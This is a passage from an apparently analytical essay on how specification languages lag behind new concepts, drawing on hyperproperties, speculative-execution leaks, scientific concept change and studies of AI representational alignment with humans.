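from {*P*} *C* {*Q*} to {*P \* R*} *C* {*Q \* R*},

where *R* describes any other memory, as long as *C* doesn't assign to variables that *R* mentions. O'Hearn and Stephen Brookes soon extended the method to programs whose parallel parts share memory.

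A language that can describe sets of cells can define the star, which means that some set of cells satisfies *P* and the remaining cells satisfy *Q*. So separation logic also made it easier to specify something that such a language could already express, this time about forty years after the concept came into use.

### Keeping a secret

In the secrecy case, researchers had an exact definition from the start but took decades to build a general language for it. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined noninterference to mean that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. For every possible sequence of commands, the second group must see the same output whether the system runs the full sequence or runs it with the first group's commands deleted. The definition covers only what users learn from the system's output, not what they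 might find out in other ways.

The same paper supplied a small language for such policies, so in one sense there was no delay. But the general-purpose languages of the 1980s expressed trace properties, which are requirements on one run at a time. Each trace property defines a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies the property if all its runs are in that set.

A one-bit example shows that no trace property can capture noninterference. A system holds a secret bit and outputs a public bit, so we can write each run as a pair (secret, output). System A may output either bit, whatever the secret is, while System B always outputs the secret bit.

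| System | Possible runs | Does it keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| A: outputs either bit | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Yes |
| B: copies the secret | (0, 0), (1, 1) | No |

No trace property accepts exactly the systems that keep the secret. Such a property would have to accept A, so its set of acceptable runs would include all four of A's runs. Both of B's runs are among those four, so the property would also accept B, which reveals the secret every time.

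The proof also works without random choices. A system that always outputs 0 keeps the secret, and so does one that always outputs 1. Together, their runs are the same four pairs, so a trace property that accepted both systems would also accept B. This version avoids the objection that A is secure only in a weak sense. If A output the secret 99 per cent of the time, an observer could guess it fairly well, even though either output would still be possible.

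McLean (1994) published a proof like the one about A and B in a paper on how secure systems combine, and credited Jim Gray with first pointing out that such requirements are not trace properties. This mattered in practice because security researchers were trying to use a theorem by Martín Abadi and Lamport to derive the behaviour of a combined system from the specifications of its parts. The theorem covers only trace properties, so it didn't apply directly to secrecy.

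Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named the wider class in 2008 and published the revised theory in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its whole set of runs, so it can contain A and leave out B. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example. If nine runs take half a second and one takes three seconds, the average is 0.75 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. A system with only the slow run would break the limit, so whether that run is acceptable depends on the others.

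Clarkson and Schneider did not provide a language for writing hyperproperties, though they thought second-order logic would be enough. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, supplied one called HyperLTL, which adds "for every run" and "for some run" to temporal logic. In words, a requirement for the one-bit system would be:

*For every run a and every run b, some run c has the secret of a and the output of b.*

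System A passes. System B fails, because if *a* is (0, 0) and *b* is (1, 1), then *c* would have to be (0, 1), which B can't produce.

Clarkson and colleagues judged their first algorithm for checking HyperLTL impractical for real programs, because its running time grew exponentially with the size of the program. HyperLTL also had Wolper's problem. According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), it can't express the requirement that at each even step a term has the same value in all runs, and one remedy is again to introduce a hidden term that alternates. Finkbeiner adds that privacy, explainability and fairness arguably fit the definition of hyperproperties, but that a single specification language for all of them "remains out of reach for now".

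### The older language that could already do it

Engineers who used TLA did not necessarily need HyperLTL to specify secrecy. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* calls TLA's inability to state hyperproperties "a fundamental limit of the language", but shows a way around it. In Wayne's example, two threads each add 1 to a counter. If both read the counter before either writes to it, the result is 1 instead of 2. Every run must end with the same result, whatever it is, and no single run can violate that requirement. Wayne therefore writes a specification that runs two copies of the program side by side and requires their results to match. A TLA tool then finds a run of the pair in which one copy ends with 1 and the other with 2.

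Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend this idea to a much larger class of requirements. In TLA, a formula can describe a whole system. Let *System(h, o)* mean that the one-bit system can have the secret *h* and the output *o*. The requirement is then

*if System(h₁, o₁) and System(h₂, o₂), then System(h₁, o₂).*

If the system allows the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), it must also allow (0, 1). For longer runs, the formula requires a third run with the secrets of the first and the public events of the second. The copies may take their steps at different moments, so Lamport and Schneider also define an operator that compares two sequences after removing repeated values.

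This is consistent with the proof about trace properties, which rules out only a single set of acceptable runs that works for every system. This formula includes a description of the particular system and changes when the system does.

In conference slides on the work, Schneider wrote that "new methods are not necessary". TLA had existed since 1990, and its tools had been in industrial use for two decades. So for part of the long delay over secrecy, engineers had a language that could express the requirement but lacked the technique for using it.

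The technique still usually requires someone to tell the tool how to construct a third run from the other two when a requirement says that one exists. It also doesn't cover requirements about probabilities, so it wouldn't catch a system that outputs the secret 99 per cent of the time.

### Leaks through timing and caches

Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that counts a secret number down to zero and outputs nothing. It satisfies a strict secrecy requirement on outputs, but anyone who times it can estimate the secret, because a larger number takes longer. Butler Lampson had warned in 1973 that programs could leak information through their running times, and in 1996 Paul Kocher showed how to recover cryptographic keys by timing the operations that use them.

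Changes in processor design made the problem worse. An instruction-set specification defines what each instruction does to memory and to the processor's registers. It traditionally omits the cache, a small fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. In the mid-1990s, common processors began to predict which way a program would branch and to run instructions ahead of time. If the prediction was wrong, the processor undid the changes to registers and memory, but the cache kept traces of what those instructions had read.

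In January 2018 researchers announced the Spectre attacks, which use those traces. A program might check that a position lies inside a table before reading that position. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads a secret beyond the end of the table and uses the secret to choose another address to read. When the check fails, the processor undoes the work, but the attacker can learn the secret by finding which address is now quick to read. A proof that the program never reads outside the table could be valid in the terms of the instruction set and still give no protection against this attack.

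This is an expressive gap like the one for cracked pipes, because two processors can hold the same values in every register and memory cell while only one has a trace of the secret in its cache.

Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed a new vocabulary in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). A contract lists the observations that running a program may reveal, such as the addresses it reads, and says whether these include reads made after the processor guesses wrongly. Hardware designers must show that if two runs give the same listed observations, an attacker sees no difference between them. Programmers must show that secrets don't affect those observations. Together the two results imply that the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. Both results compare pairs of runs, which the existing theory of hyperproperties already covered, but engineers still had to add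 the observations as new terms.

The seL4 project met the same problem in an operating system. seL4 is a small kernel, the core of an operating system, with computer-checked proofs of its correctness. Its developers proved in 2013 that it could enforce a form of noninterference, but the proof excluded leaks through timing. In 2019 Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed dividing the hardware's caches between users where possible, clearing the rest when the kernel switches users, and making each switch take a fixed time. They argued that this could be proved to work without predicting how long each instruction takes. The proof would only have to assume that the time depends in some fixed, unknown way on certain parts of the hardware, and show that secrets can't affect those parts. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues formalised this requirement for operating systems in general.

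These methods depend on a complete list of what affects timing. In 2022 the Hertzbleed attack showed that some processors change their clock speed according to the data they process. Code could leak a secret this way even if the secret never affected which instructions ran or which addresses they read. A contract that listed only instructions and addresses would have missed this leak, so adding a new term to a contract can close one gap and leave another undiscovered.

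### Recognising a pedestrian

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first released in 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask how to specify the software a car uses to distinguish people from other objects. They think specifications for such learned components are hard, and perhaps sometimes impossible, to write, so they propose specifying the whole car instead. For example, "Keep at least a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write and doesn't mention the car's neural network.

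A proof of this requirement still needs an assumption about the network, such as that it reports every object within 50 metres and misjudges the distance by at most one metre. This assumption uses the word "object", but the network receives only pixels. A street with a pedestrian and a street with a life-size photograph of one could produce identical pixels, so no formula about the pixels of a single picture defines "pedestrian" exactly. More sensors might distinguish the two streets, but people would still have to label examples to give "pedestrian" its meaning.

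Researchers have made more progress where a system's inputs are quantities that already have names. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove that neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions met certain requirements. Those networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could write the requirements in familiar terms.

For pictures, verification tools mostly check robustness, meaning that the network gives a picture the same label however its pixels change, as long as none changes by more than a small amount. This check needs no definition of a pedestrian, but without one it can't establish that the label is right. A network would pass if it labeled a picture of a pedestrian "mailbox" and gave the same label after every such change.

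The position in 2026 is much the same. Engineers can specify the whole vehicle and prove that recognition is robust to small changes in particular pictures, but they judge recognition itself mainly by its error rate on examples people have labelled.

### Whether the delays are getting longer

The table lists the cases in the order their concepts came into use. Several dates are approximate. For the even-step requirement, the first date is the date of the language that lacked it.

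| Concept | In use | How people noticed the lack | Language | Years since use began | Years since notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory cells | 1960 | Proofs about list programs became hard (1972) | Separation logic, 2002 | 42 | 30 |
| Programs that never end | 1961 | Methods assumed that programs halt (1976) | Temporal logic, 1977 | 16 | 1 |
| Every even step | 1977 | A proof about temporal logic (1981) | Grammar operators, 1981 | 4 | 0 |
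| Secrecy between users | 1982 | A theorem about combined systems didn't apply (1994) | HyperLTL, 2014 | 32 | 20 |
| Leaks through speculative execution | 1995 | Attacks (2018) | Hardware–software contracts, 2021 | 26 | 3 |
| Learned perception | 2012 | Researchers looked for a specification (2016) | None for recognition itself | 14 so far | 10 so far |

Neither measure of delay rises steadily. The longest completed delay is one of the oldest, and the contracts for speculative execution came only three years after the attacks. But in a table this small, the choice of dates matters more than any trend. The delay for secrecy is 32 years if we end it at HyperLTL, eight if we count TLA as sufficient, and zero if we count Goguen and Meseguer's own small language. The delay for speculative execution would be 48 years rather than three if we started from Lampson's warning about timing.

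The cases also aren't a fair sample, because the table can include only gaps that someone has noticed. Recent gaps are especially likely to be missing. Nobody could have listed speculative execution in 2010, although processors that used it had been on sale for about fifteen years.

A rich fixed language could have covered most of these gaps. Set theory, for example, could have defined "eventually", the separating conjunction, even steps and noninterference before anyone invented special notation for them. The new languages mainly made requirements shorter to write or easier to check. But for caches and pedestrians, the old vocabulary left out something about the world that people needed to mention. These are also the two newest cases, which is weak evidence that such gaps are becoming more common.

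Even a constant delay could leave more concepts without a specification if new ones arrived faster. If a usable language takes 20 years to appear, one important new concept a year leaves about 20 without a language at any time, and ten a year eventually leaves about 200. The historical delays therefore can't settle the growth claim without an estimate of how quickly upgrades will introduce concepts that matter for safety.

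In all six cases, people also understood the concept before they had a good language for it. Goguen and Meseguer could explain noninterference in one sentence, and the engineers who designed speculative processors knew that the processors had caches. Even "pedestrian" is a human concept, although a network has to learn to recognise one. Since none of the six concepts was known only to a machine, we can't use these cases to estimate how long people would take to specify a concept that nobody could explain to them.

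## How requirements and measurements survived changes of scientific concepts

Concept changes in science are a harder test than the computing cases, because nobody had the later concept when people wrote the earlier statements. No chemist in 1750 had the idea of oxygen, and Newton didn't know that a particle gets harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light. Yet many old measurements and rules are still usable. The question for specifications is whether the people who wrote those statements could have ensured this in advance, or whether later scientists had to make them usable.

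### Kinds that overlap

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that successive scientific theories can be "incommensurable". The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit fits a whole number of times into both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn repeatedly denied meaning that such theories cannot be compared, though many readers understood him that way. Kuhn's *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) makes the narrower claim that after some changes, people cannot define every term of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

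Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, traces the problem to words for kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Two kinds can't share members unless one includes the other, so no dog is also a cat. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. These two kinds overlap and neither includes the other, so one language can't use both as kinds. People can still learn both systems, but Kuhn says this makes them "bilinguals, not translators", who must always remember which system they are using.

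Suppose a patron in 1500 required an almanac to give every planet's position in the sky to within one degree. A Copernican who kept that wording would leave out the Sun and the Moon and have to include the Earth, which has no position in its own sky. The almanac's maker can easily fix this by listing the seven bodies the patron meant. A specification language has no rule against overlapping terms, so it can also define "Ptolemaic planet" and "Copernican planet" side by side. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, allows such additions but says that people must keep them separate from the words they use to describe and predict the world. An engineer who only wants to check an almanac can accept this restriction.

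Old vocabularies can also contain factual assumptions. According to Kuhn, chemists in 1750 still treated being liquid as essential to water, and they did not reclassify substances so that one substance could be solid, liquid or gas until the 1780s. A warehouse rule from 1750 might have read, "Keep water away from the quicklime." Quicklime becomes dangerously hot when it gets wet, and it reacts with steam too. Under the classification of the time, a room full of steam would satisfy the rule. A modern chemist can translate "water" as "liquid H₂O", which picks out almost exactly the old samples. That translation is faithful but still permits steam, so the chemist has to know the rule's purpose to fix it.

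Kuhn found a deeper assumption in how students learn Newton's terms. They can learn "mass" through the second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discover the law of gravity by observation, or they can learn it through the law of gravity and then discover the second law. If the Moon's motion didn't match the theory, a physicist who had learned the first way could change the law of gravity, and one who had learned the second way could change the second law. Neither physicist could give up both laws without losing the meaning of "mass". A specification in Newtonian terms therefore can't coherently describe a world where both laws fail, or include a requirement for it.

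### A language that nobody could translate

If the philosopher Davidson (1973) is right in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, it makes no sense to suppose that an upgraded system's concepts could be too foreign to translate at all. Such concepts would have to belong to a language whose sentences were mostly true but which we could not translate. But Tarski's test for a theory of truth requires, for each sentence of the foreign language, a statement of the form "that sentence is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is its translation into our own. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation, so we can't make sense of such a language.

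Davidson also argues that an interpreter has to assume a great deal of agreement. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The friend may have made a mistake, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can choose between these explanations only because we take most of the friend's other beliefs to be true. Davidson says that in unclear cases, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide whether the disagreement is about facts or about concepts. The cooling plant's operators would face the same choice if the classifier called a plant "disturbed" when it seemed steady to them.

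Davidson's argument is reassuring about total failure of translation, but a single missing word like "cracked" can make a specification unsafe. Davidson accepts that one language may have a term that no expression in another matches, and says that we can identify such a failure because the rest of the translation works. He also points out that Kuhn describes old science very well in modern language, but a specification needs old words for new things. Davidson sets this difference aside in a parenthesis: "I shall neglect possible asymmetries."

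One of Davidson's examples resembles a series of upgrades. In his example, we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson replies that if a Saturnian claimed to be translating Plutonian, we would have to ask whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. Similarly, if version 3 of a controller approved version 4's concepts, operators could rely on that approval only as far as they understood version 3.

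### One requirement and two masses

Suppose a nineteenth-century engineer required that a charged particle's mass stay within 1 per cent of its starting value. A later machine accelerates the particle from rest to 0.6 of the speed of light. Physicists after Einstein can read "mass" as rest mass, *m*, which doesn't change with speed, or as relativistic mass, *M*, which does. Its formula appears in a letter by Einstein that Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, quotes:

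*M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)*

At 0.6 of light speed, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so *M* is 1.25 times *m*. The particle meets the requirement if "mass" means rest mass but fails it by a wide margin if "mass" means relativistic mass.

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of these two quantities Newtonians meant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that their word "partially referred" to both. On this view, a Newtonian statement is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise it has no definite truth value.

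| Speed, as a share of light speed | Increase in rest mass | Increase in relativistic mass | "Within 1 per cent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005% | True |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.99% | True |
| 0.60 | 0 | 25% | No definite answer |

At one kilometre per second, the two masses differ by about six parts in a trillion, so the engineer could not have noticed the ambiguity. Padoa's method also shows that "mass" was ambiguous, because two interpretations of it fit everything Newtonians had measured but differ at high speed.

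The choice between them depends on why the engineer wanted the limit. If the engineer was worried that the particle might lose material, rest mass is the right reading. But cyclotrons, an early type of accelerator, pushed particles in circles with a voltage that alternated at a fixed rate, and the time for each lap was proportional to relativistic mass. At 0.6 times the speed of light, a lap would take 25 per cent longer than at the start, and the particle would fall out of step with the voltage. An engineer who wanted to prevent that needed a limit on relativistic mass.

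"Mass" was the result of an earlier split. Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* points out that before Newton nobody distinguished mass from weight, so "heavier than" could mean either "more massive than" or "weighs more than". A five-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a two-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs less than half as much, and the old term doesn't settle which is heavier. Field adds that future physicists may find similar splits in our own terms. A specification that is clear to everyone today could therefore be ambiguous in cases that arise later.

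### Translating one use at a time

Some abandoned terms seem at first to refer to nothing. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought air without phlogiston could absorb more of it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher noticed that neither obvious translation of Priestley's term works. If the term never refers to anything, Priestley said nothing true about the gas he collected. Translating it as "oxygen" every time loses the mistaken theory that gave the term its meaning.

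Kitcher's solution was to translate each use separately. Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he described breathing the gas, but to nothing when he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. We can sort requirements the same way. "Give the patient dephlogisticated air" is a usable instruction to give oxygen. But phlogiston doesn't exist, so a literal check of "store the charcoal so that no phlogiston escapes" would pass every warehouse, even one that was burning down. Only someone who knew that the rule was meant to prevent fires could recover a usable requirement from it.

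Other uses don't fit clearly into either group. Suppose a rule prohibited letting the air in a sealed room become "phlogisticated" while people were inside. A modern engineer would find two changes in the air, a loss of oxygen and a build-up of carbon dioxide, and would need to control both. The rule had a sensible purpose, but the old word names neither change.

The chemists of the time could not have done this sorting beforehand. Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that even Kitcher grants that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first. In Kitcher's account, new evidence in the 1780s, especially from weighing, counted against the phlogiston theory. Burning turned out to absorb oxygen from the air and release nothing like phlogiston.

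### The old theory as a special case

Physics often allows a more systematic recovery. Friedman (2002) argues in *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science* that the framework adopted after a scientific revolution includes the earlier one as a special case, although people working in the earlier framework could not have formulated the later one. In relativity, for example, a particle's momentum is *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At low speeds the square root is almost 1, so the momentum is almost Newton's *mv*. But nobody in 1700 could have formulated Einstein's theory of gravity, because it uses a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann introduced only in the 1850s.

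Set theory can define Riemann's geometry, so a rich enough fixed language could already have expressed it in 1700, just as the cooling plant's language could already express "disturbed". But nobody then had evidence that this geometry described gravity.

*Meaning spaces* discusses a passage in which Kuhn objects to this kind of recovery. The equations that physicists derive for low speeds look like Newton's laws, but their symbols still have Einstein's meanings, so in Kuhn's view they are not Newton's laws. This makes no practical difference to the limit on mass up to about 14 per cent of light speed, because both readings give the same answer. Above that speed his objection matters, because someone who treats the two laws as identical will not notice that the requirement has become ambiguous.

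Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, gives a reason to think that such recoveries are more than luck. If an old theory and its replacement both succeed in the same range of applications, Schurz's theorem implies that, under certain conditions, some expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond, within that range, to expressions of the new one. Schurz applies the theorem to phlogiston and mass. An engineer could take it as grounds for thinking that a useful old requirement probably has a modern counterpart. But the theorem relates two theories that people already have, so the engineer can't use it to predict what the counterpart will be.

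### Saving a statement by changing its terms

People can also keep an old sentence true by redefining the words in it. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963–64, follows an imaginary class through the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is *V − E + F = 2*, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits the formula, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, but the students then think of solids that don't.

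| Solid | *V − E + F* | Change of definition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra that share an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces must meet at each edge |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | A polyhedron can't have a tunnel through it |

Lakatos used the term "monster-barring" for defending a claim by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. The sentence "every polyhedron satisfies Euler's formula" stays the same, but it covers fewer solids each time "polyhedron" is redefined. Similarly, if an upgraded controller sometimes failed to open the valve in an emergency, the developer could keep the wording of the requirement and redefine "emergency" to exclude those occasions.

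Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the exception. The classic proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible with a picture frame. Mathematicians can then restrict the formula to solids for which the step works. They later found a more general formula, *V − E + F* = 2 − 2*h*, for a connected surface with *h* tunnels, which gives the correct 0 for the frame. This change of concept explained the exception that barring the frame had only hidden. An approver can look for the same difference by asking whether anything supports a new definition besides the fact that it removes a failure.

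### A change that preserved the measurements

People planned for continuity before they changed the concept of the kilogram. From 1889, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over the following century, the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart in mass by around 50 micrograms. By definition, the cylinder's mass was still exactly one kilogram, whatever happened to it.

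Since May 2019, the definition has instead fixed the Planck constant, a basic quantity of quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Scientists first measured the constant in terms of the old kilogram, waited until different methods agreed closely, and then adopted the measured value as exact. The cylinder's mass was therefore still one kilogram immediately after the change, but with an uncertainty of about 10 micrograms. A shop weight that had to be within 50 milligrams of a kilogram would get the same result before and after, since its tolerance is 5,000 times that uncertainty.

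Even this careful change didn't preserve everything. The volt that laboratories had used since 1990 shifted by about one part in ten million, which the best laboratories could detect. "The cylinder's mass is exactly one kilogram" had been true by definition, but became a claim that measurement could show to be false. Similarly, one physicist could treat Newton's second law as part of the meaning of "mass" while another treated it as a discovery.

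The 2019 redefinition of the kilogram is better evidence for extending a specification at the time of an upgrade than for fixing one beforehand. Its planners understood both the old and new definitions and had instruments that could compare them. The people who adopted the metal cylinder as the standard in 1889 could not have written the new definition, because it relies on a constant that Max Planck introduced only in 1900.

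### Writing down where a requirement applies

The history of science gives good reason to expect that people can recover most useful old claims in hindsight. But those who did so already knew about oxygen, relativity or the Planck constant. Someone who has to write a specification before the new concepts arrive can't list them, but might be able to say how far to trust the present ones.

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a way to judge what a theory's terms refer to before the theory is replaced. Under this proposal, a term can refer only to what someone could specify within the range where its theory makes accurate predictions. In the early 1910s, for example, Ernest Rutherford's team fired charged particles at metal foil and inferred that each atom has a small, dense nucleus. The particles didn't have enough energy to reveal what was inside it. In Rivat's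 account, "nucleus" therefore referred to a dense lump of charge, not individual neutrons, and the claim that atoms have nuclei survived when physicists found the parts of the nucleus.

Rivat also shows how to allow for unknown corrections. Galileo's law gives falling objects a constant acceleration *g*. For an object at height *z*, Rivat replaces *g* with

*g(1 + a₁z/z₀ + a₂(z/z₀)² + …)*

where *z₀* is a height beyond which the law may fail and the *a*'s are unknown numbers. We now know that gravity is about 0.03 per cent weaker at one kilometre and 3 per cent weaker at 100 kilometres. Someone who had only Galileo's law could not have calculated those figures, but could have written that a requirement applied up to the greatest height at which anyone had tested the law.

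The nineteenth-century engineer could likewise have limited the requirement on mass to speeds below one kilometre per second. The requirement would then not cover a particle at 0.6 of light speed, and the operators would know they needed a new one. This resembles the nuclear rule that sends accidents of a new type to the regulator. Scientists sometimes know where a concept is likely to fail. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* notes that physicists generally expect some quantities in Einstein's theory of gravity to make no sense at very small scales, but they still use them because they have no clear replacement.

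But a stated range works only for quantities that the author thought to include. Newton's physics already included speed, so an engineer could set a limit on it without knowing why it mattered. But the cooling plant's three readings could all stay within their tested ranges while a crack grew. If the author listed every measurable quantity, almost any upgrade would fall outside some tested range, and the regulator would have to review nearly every upgrade. Another limitation is that Rivat developed the method for physics, where theories have numerical ranges, and admits that other sciences probably need a looser notion of range.

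### Shared senses and shared purposes

These cases may make translation look easier than it will be with AI systems, because the people on both sides of each change had much in common. Chemists who believed in phlogiston and chemists who didn't could watch the same candle, use the same balance, and want many of the same things, such as breathable air and warehouses safe from fire. McDowell (2025) argues that understanding an old scientific vocabulary means recognising the problems that people developed it to solve. A machine with different sensors and goals might have developed its concepts to solve problems that people don't recognise.

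This objection's point about purposes is weaker than it looks. How to read "keep water away from the quicklime" depends on the purpose of the person who wrote the rule, and later people can understand that purpose whatever the controller is trying to do. The difference between human and machine senses is also a smaller obstacle when engineers can connect the machine's sensors to their own instruments, as they could with the microphone.

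The objection is stronger when it concerns learning. Kuhn stresses that students don't learn a word like "force" mainly from a definition. Someone who already uses the word shows them examples of where it applies and where it doesn't. In each of the scientific changes, some people could teach the new concepts this way because they also knew the old ones. Lavoisier knew the phlogiston theory, and Einstein had learned Newton's mechanics. If only a machine has the new concept, the machine has to supply the examples, and no human who already understands the concept can tell the engineers whether they have learned it correctly.

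## Whether AI systems' concepts move away from ours as they improve

The growth claim assumes that concepts people lack become more common, or harder to define, as systems improve. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing how systems and people arrange the same pictures or words, and by searching individual systems for concepts people lack.

Whether an AI system's concepts move away from ours may depend on how it learned. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so human concepts shape it from the start. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Developers also train some language models by rewarding correct final answers, which does nothing to keep the models' reasoning in ordinary language.

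### Whether models are becoming more alike

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of the input. Two networks' lists may have different lengths, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Suppose a vision model processes 1,001 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, a researcher finds the ten others with the closest representations, does the same for its caption, and counts how many of the ten match. If the two models' representations were unrelated, the expected share of matching neighbours would be *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, which here is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

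In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used measures of this kind to propose the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They argued that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. If human concepts reflect the same reality, very capable machines might end up with concepts much like ours.

Part of this trend came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two biases that favour large models. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the lists divided by the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer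 networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer belong to their photographs, recompute the score many times, and count only similarity that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. When the reported score is the highest of several, they take the highest from each shuffle too. After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, although the distances between those neighbours differed from network to network.

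In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such criteria by how much agreement they require. The original hypothesis claims the strongest form of agreement, but neighbour overlap is among the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, which becomes easier to find as models grow.

 

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) doubts that the agreement Gröger and colleagues found is genuine. Even if it is, systems that agree in this way could still differ in ways that matter to a specification. For example, two controllers might both treat a plant at 79 bar as most similar to one at 81 bar, while only one of them puts the two in different categories.

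Language models differ most over such fine distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each pair of models, they compared how the two ranked pairs of sentences by similarity. The correlation between rankings was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree overall and among close neighbours, not whether agreement rises as models grow.

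They also changed the sentences that one model in each pair received. Changes such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping roles, as in changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely affected it. A high score therefore doesn't show that two models agree about who did what to whom, which is essential to a requirement such as "the operator can override the controller". Lists of made-up words still produced a correlation of 0.31, so some of the agreement has little to do with meaning.

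### Comparisons with people

Models could also become more like one another while moving away from people. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this for vision in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, using brain scans of people looking at photographs. They fitted a simple formula to predict activity at each point in the brain from a model's representation of the same photograph. Models that did better on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, resembled one another more and predicted brain activity better. In the higher visual areas, the median prediction score was roughly 60 per cent of the maximum possible given the noise in the scans.

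This is good evidence that better vision models contain more of what human vision uses. But the tests use the model to predict the brain, so a model could score well and also contain many features that no brain has, which are the features the growth claim is about.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compares how 20 people and five language models rated the meanings of 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality and emotion. The models, from smallest to largest by estimated size, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Agreement with people rose with model size on eight dimensions, but did not rise significantly on emotion or animacy (how alive a word's referent seems). In recordings of people's brains as they listened to stories, the models differed from people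 most on animacy, emotion and socialness. A requirement not to distress patients would depend on concepts like these.

The order is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek-v3 ranks below GPT-4 although it came out more than a year later. All four other models resembled people significantly more than GPT-3.5 did, so much of the overall trend could come from the gap between GPT-3.5 and the rest. People also chose the ten dimensions, so a model's ratings on them can't reveal whether it has a dimension that people lack.

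Neither study contradicts Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argued that the gap could narrow until machines match people and widen after that. Testing their prediction requires systems well above human ability, which have existed in chess for decades.

### What AlphaZero learned from its own games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing whether a system's concepts move away from ours as it improves, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They fitted probes to the activity of versions of the network from throughout its training to look for human chess concepts. These included whether a player is in check, whether a piece can capture the queen, and several scores from Stockfish 8, a chess program that people wrote.

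Most probes worked poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. By about 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's evaluations implied relative piece values close to those beginners learn. So AlphaZero acquired many human concepts as it became stronger, even though it had never seen a human game.

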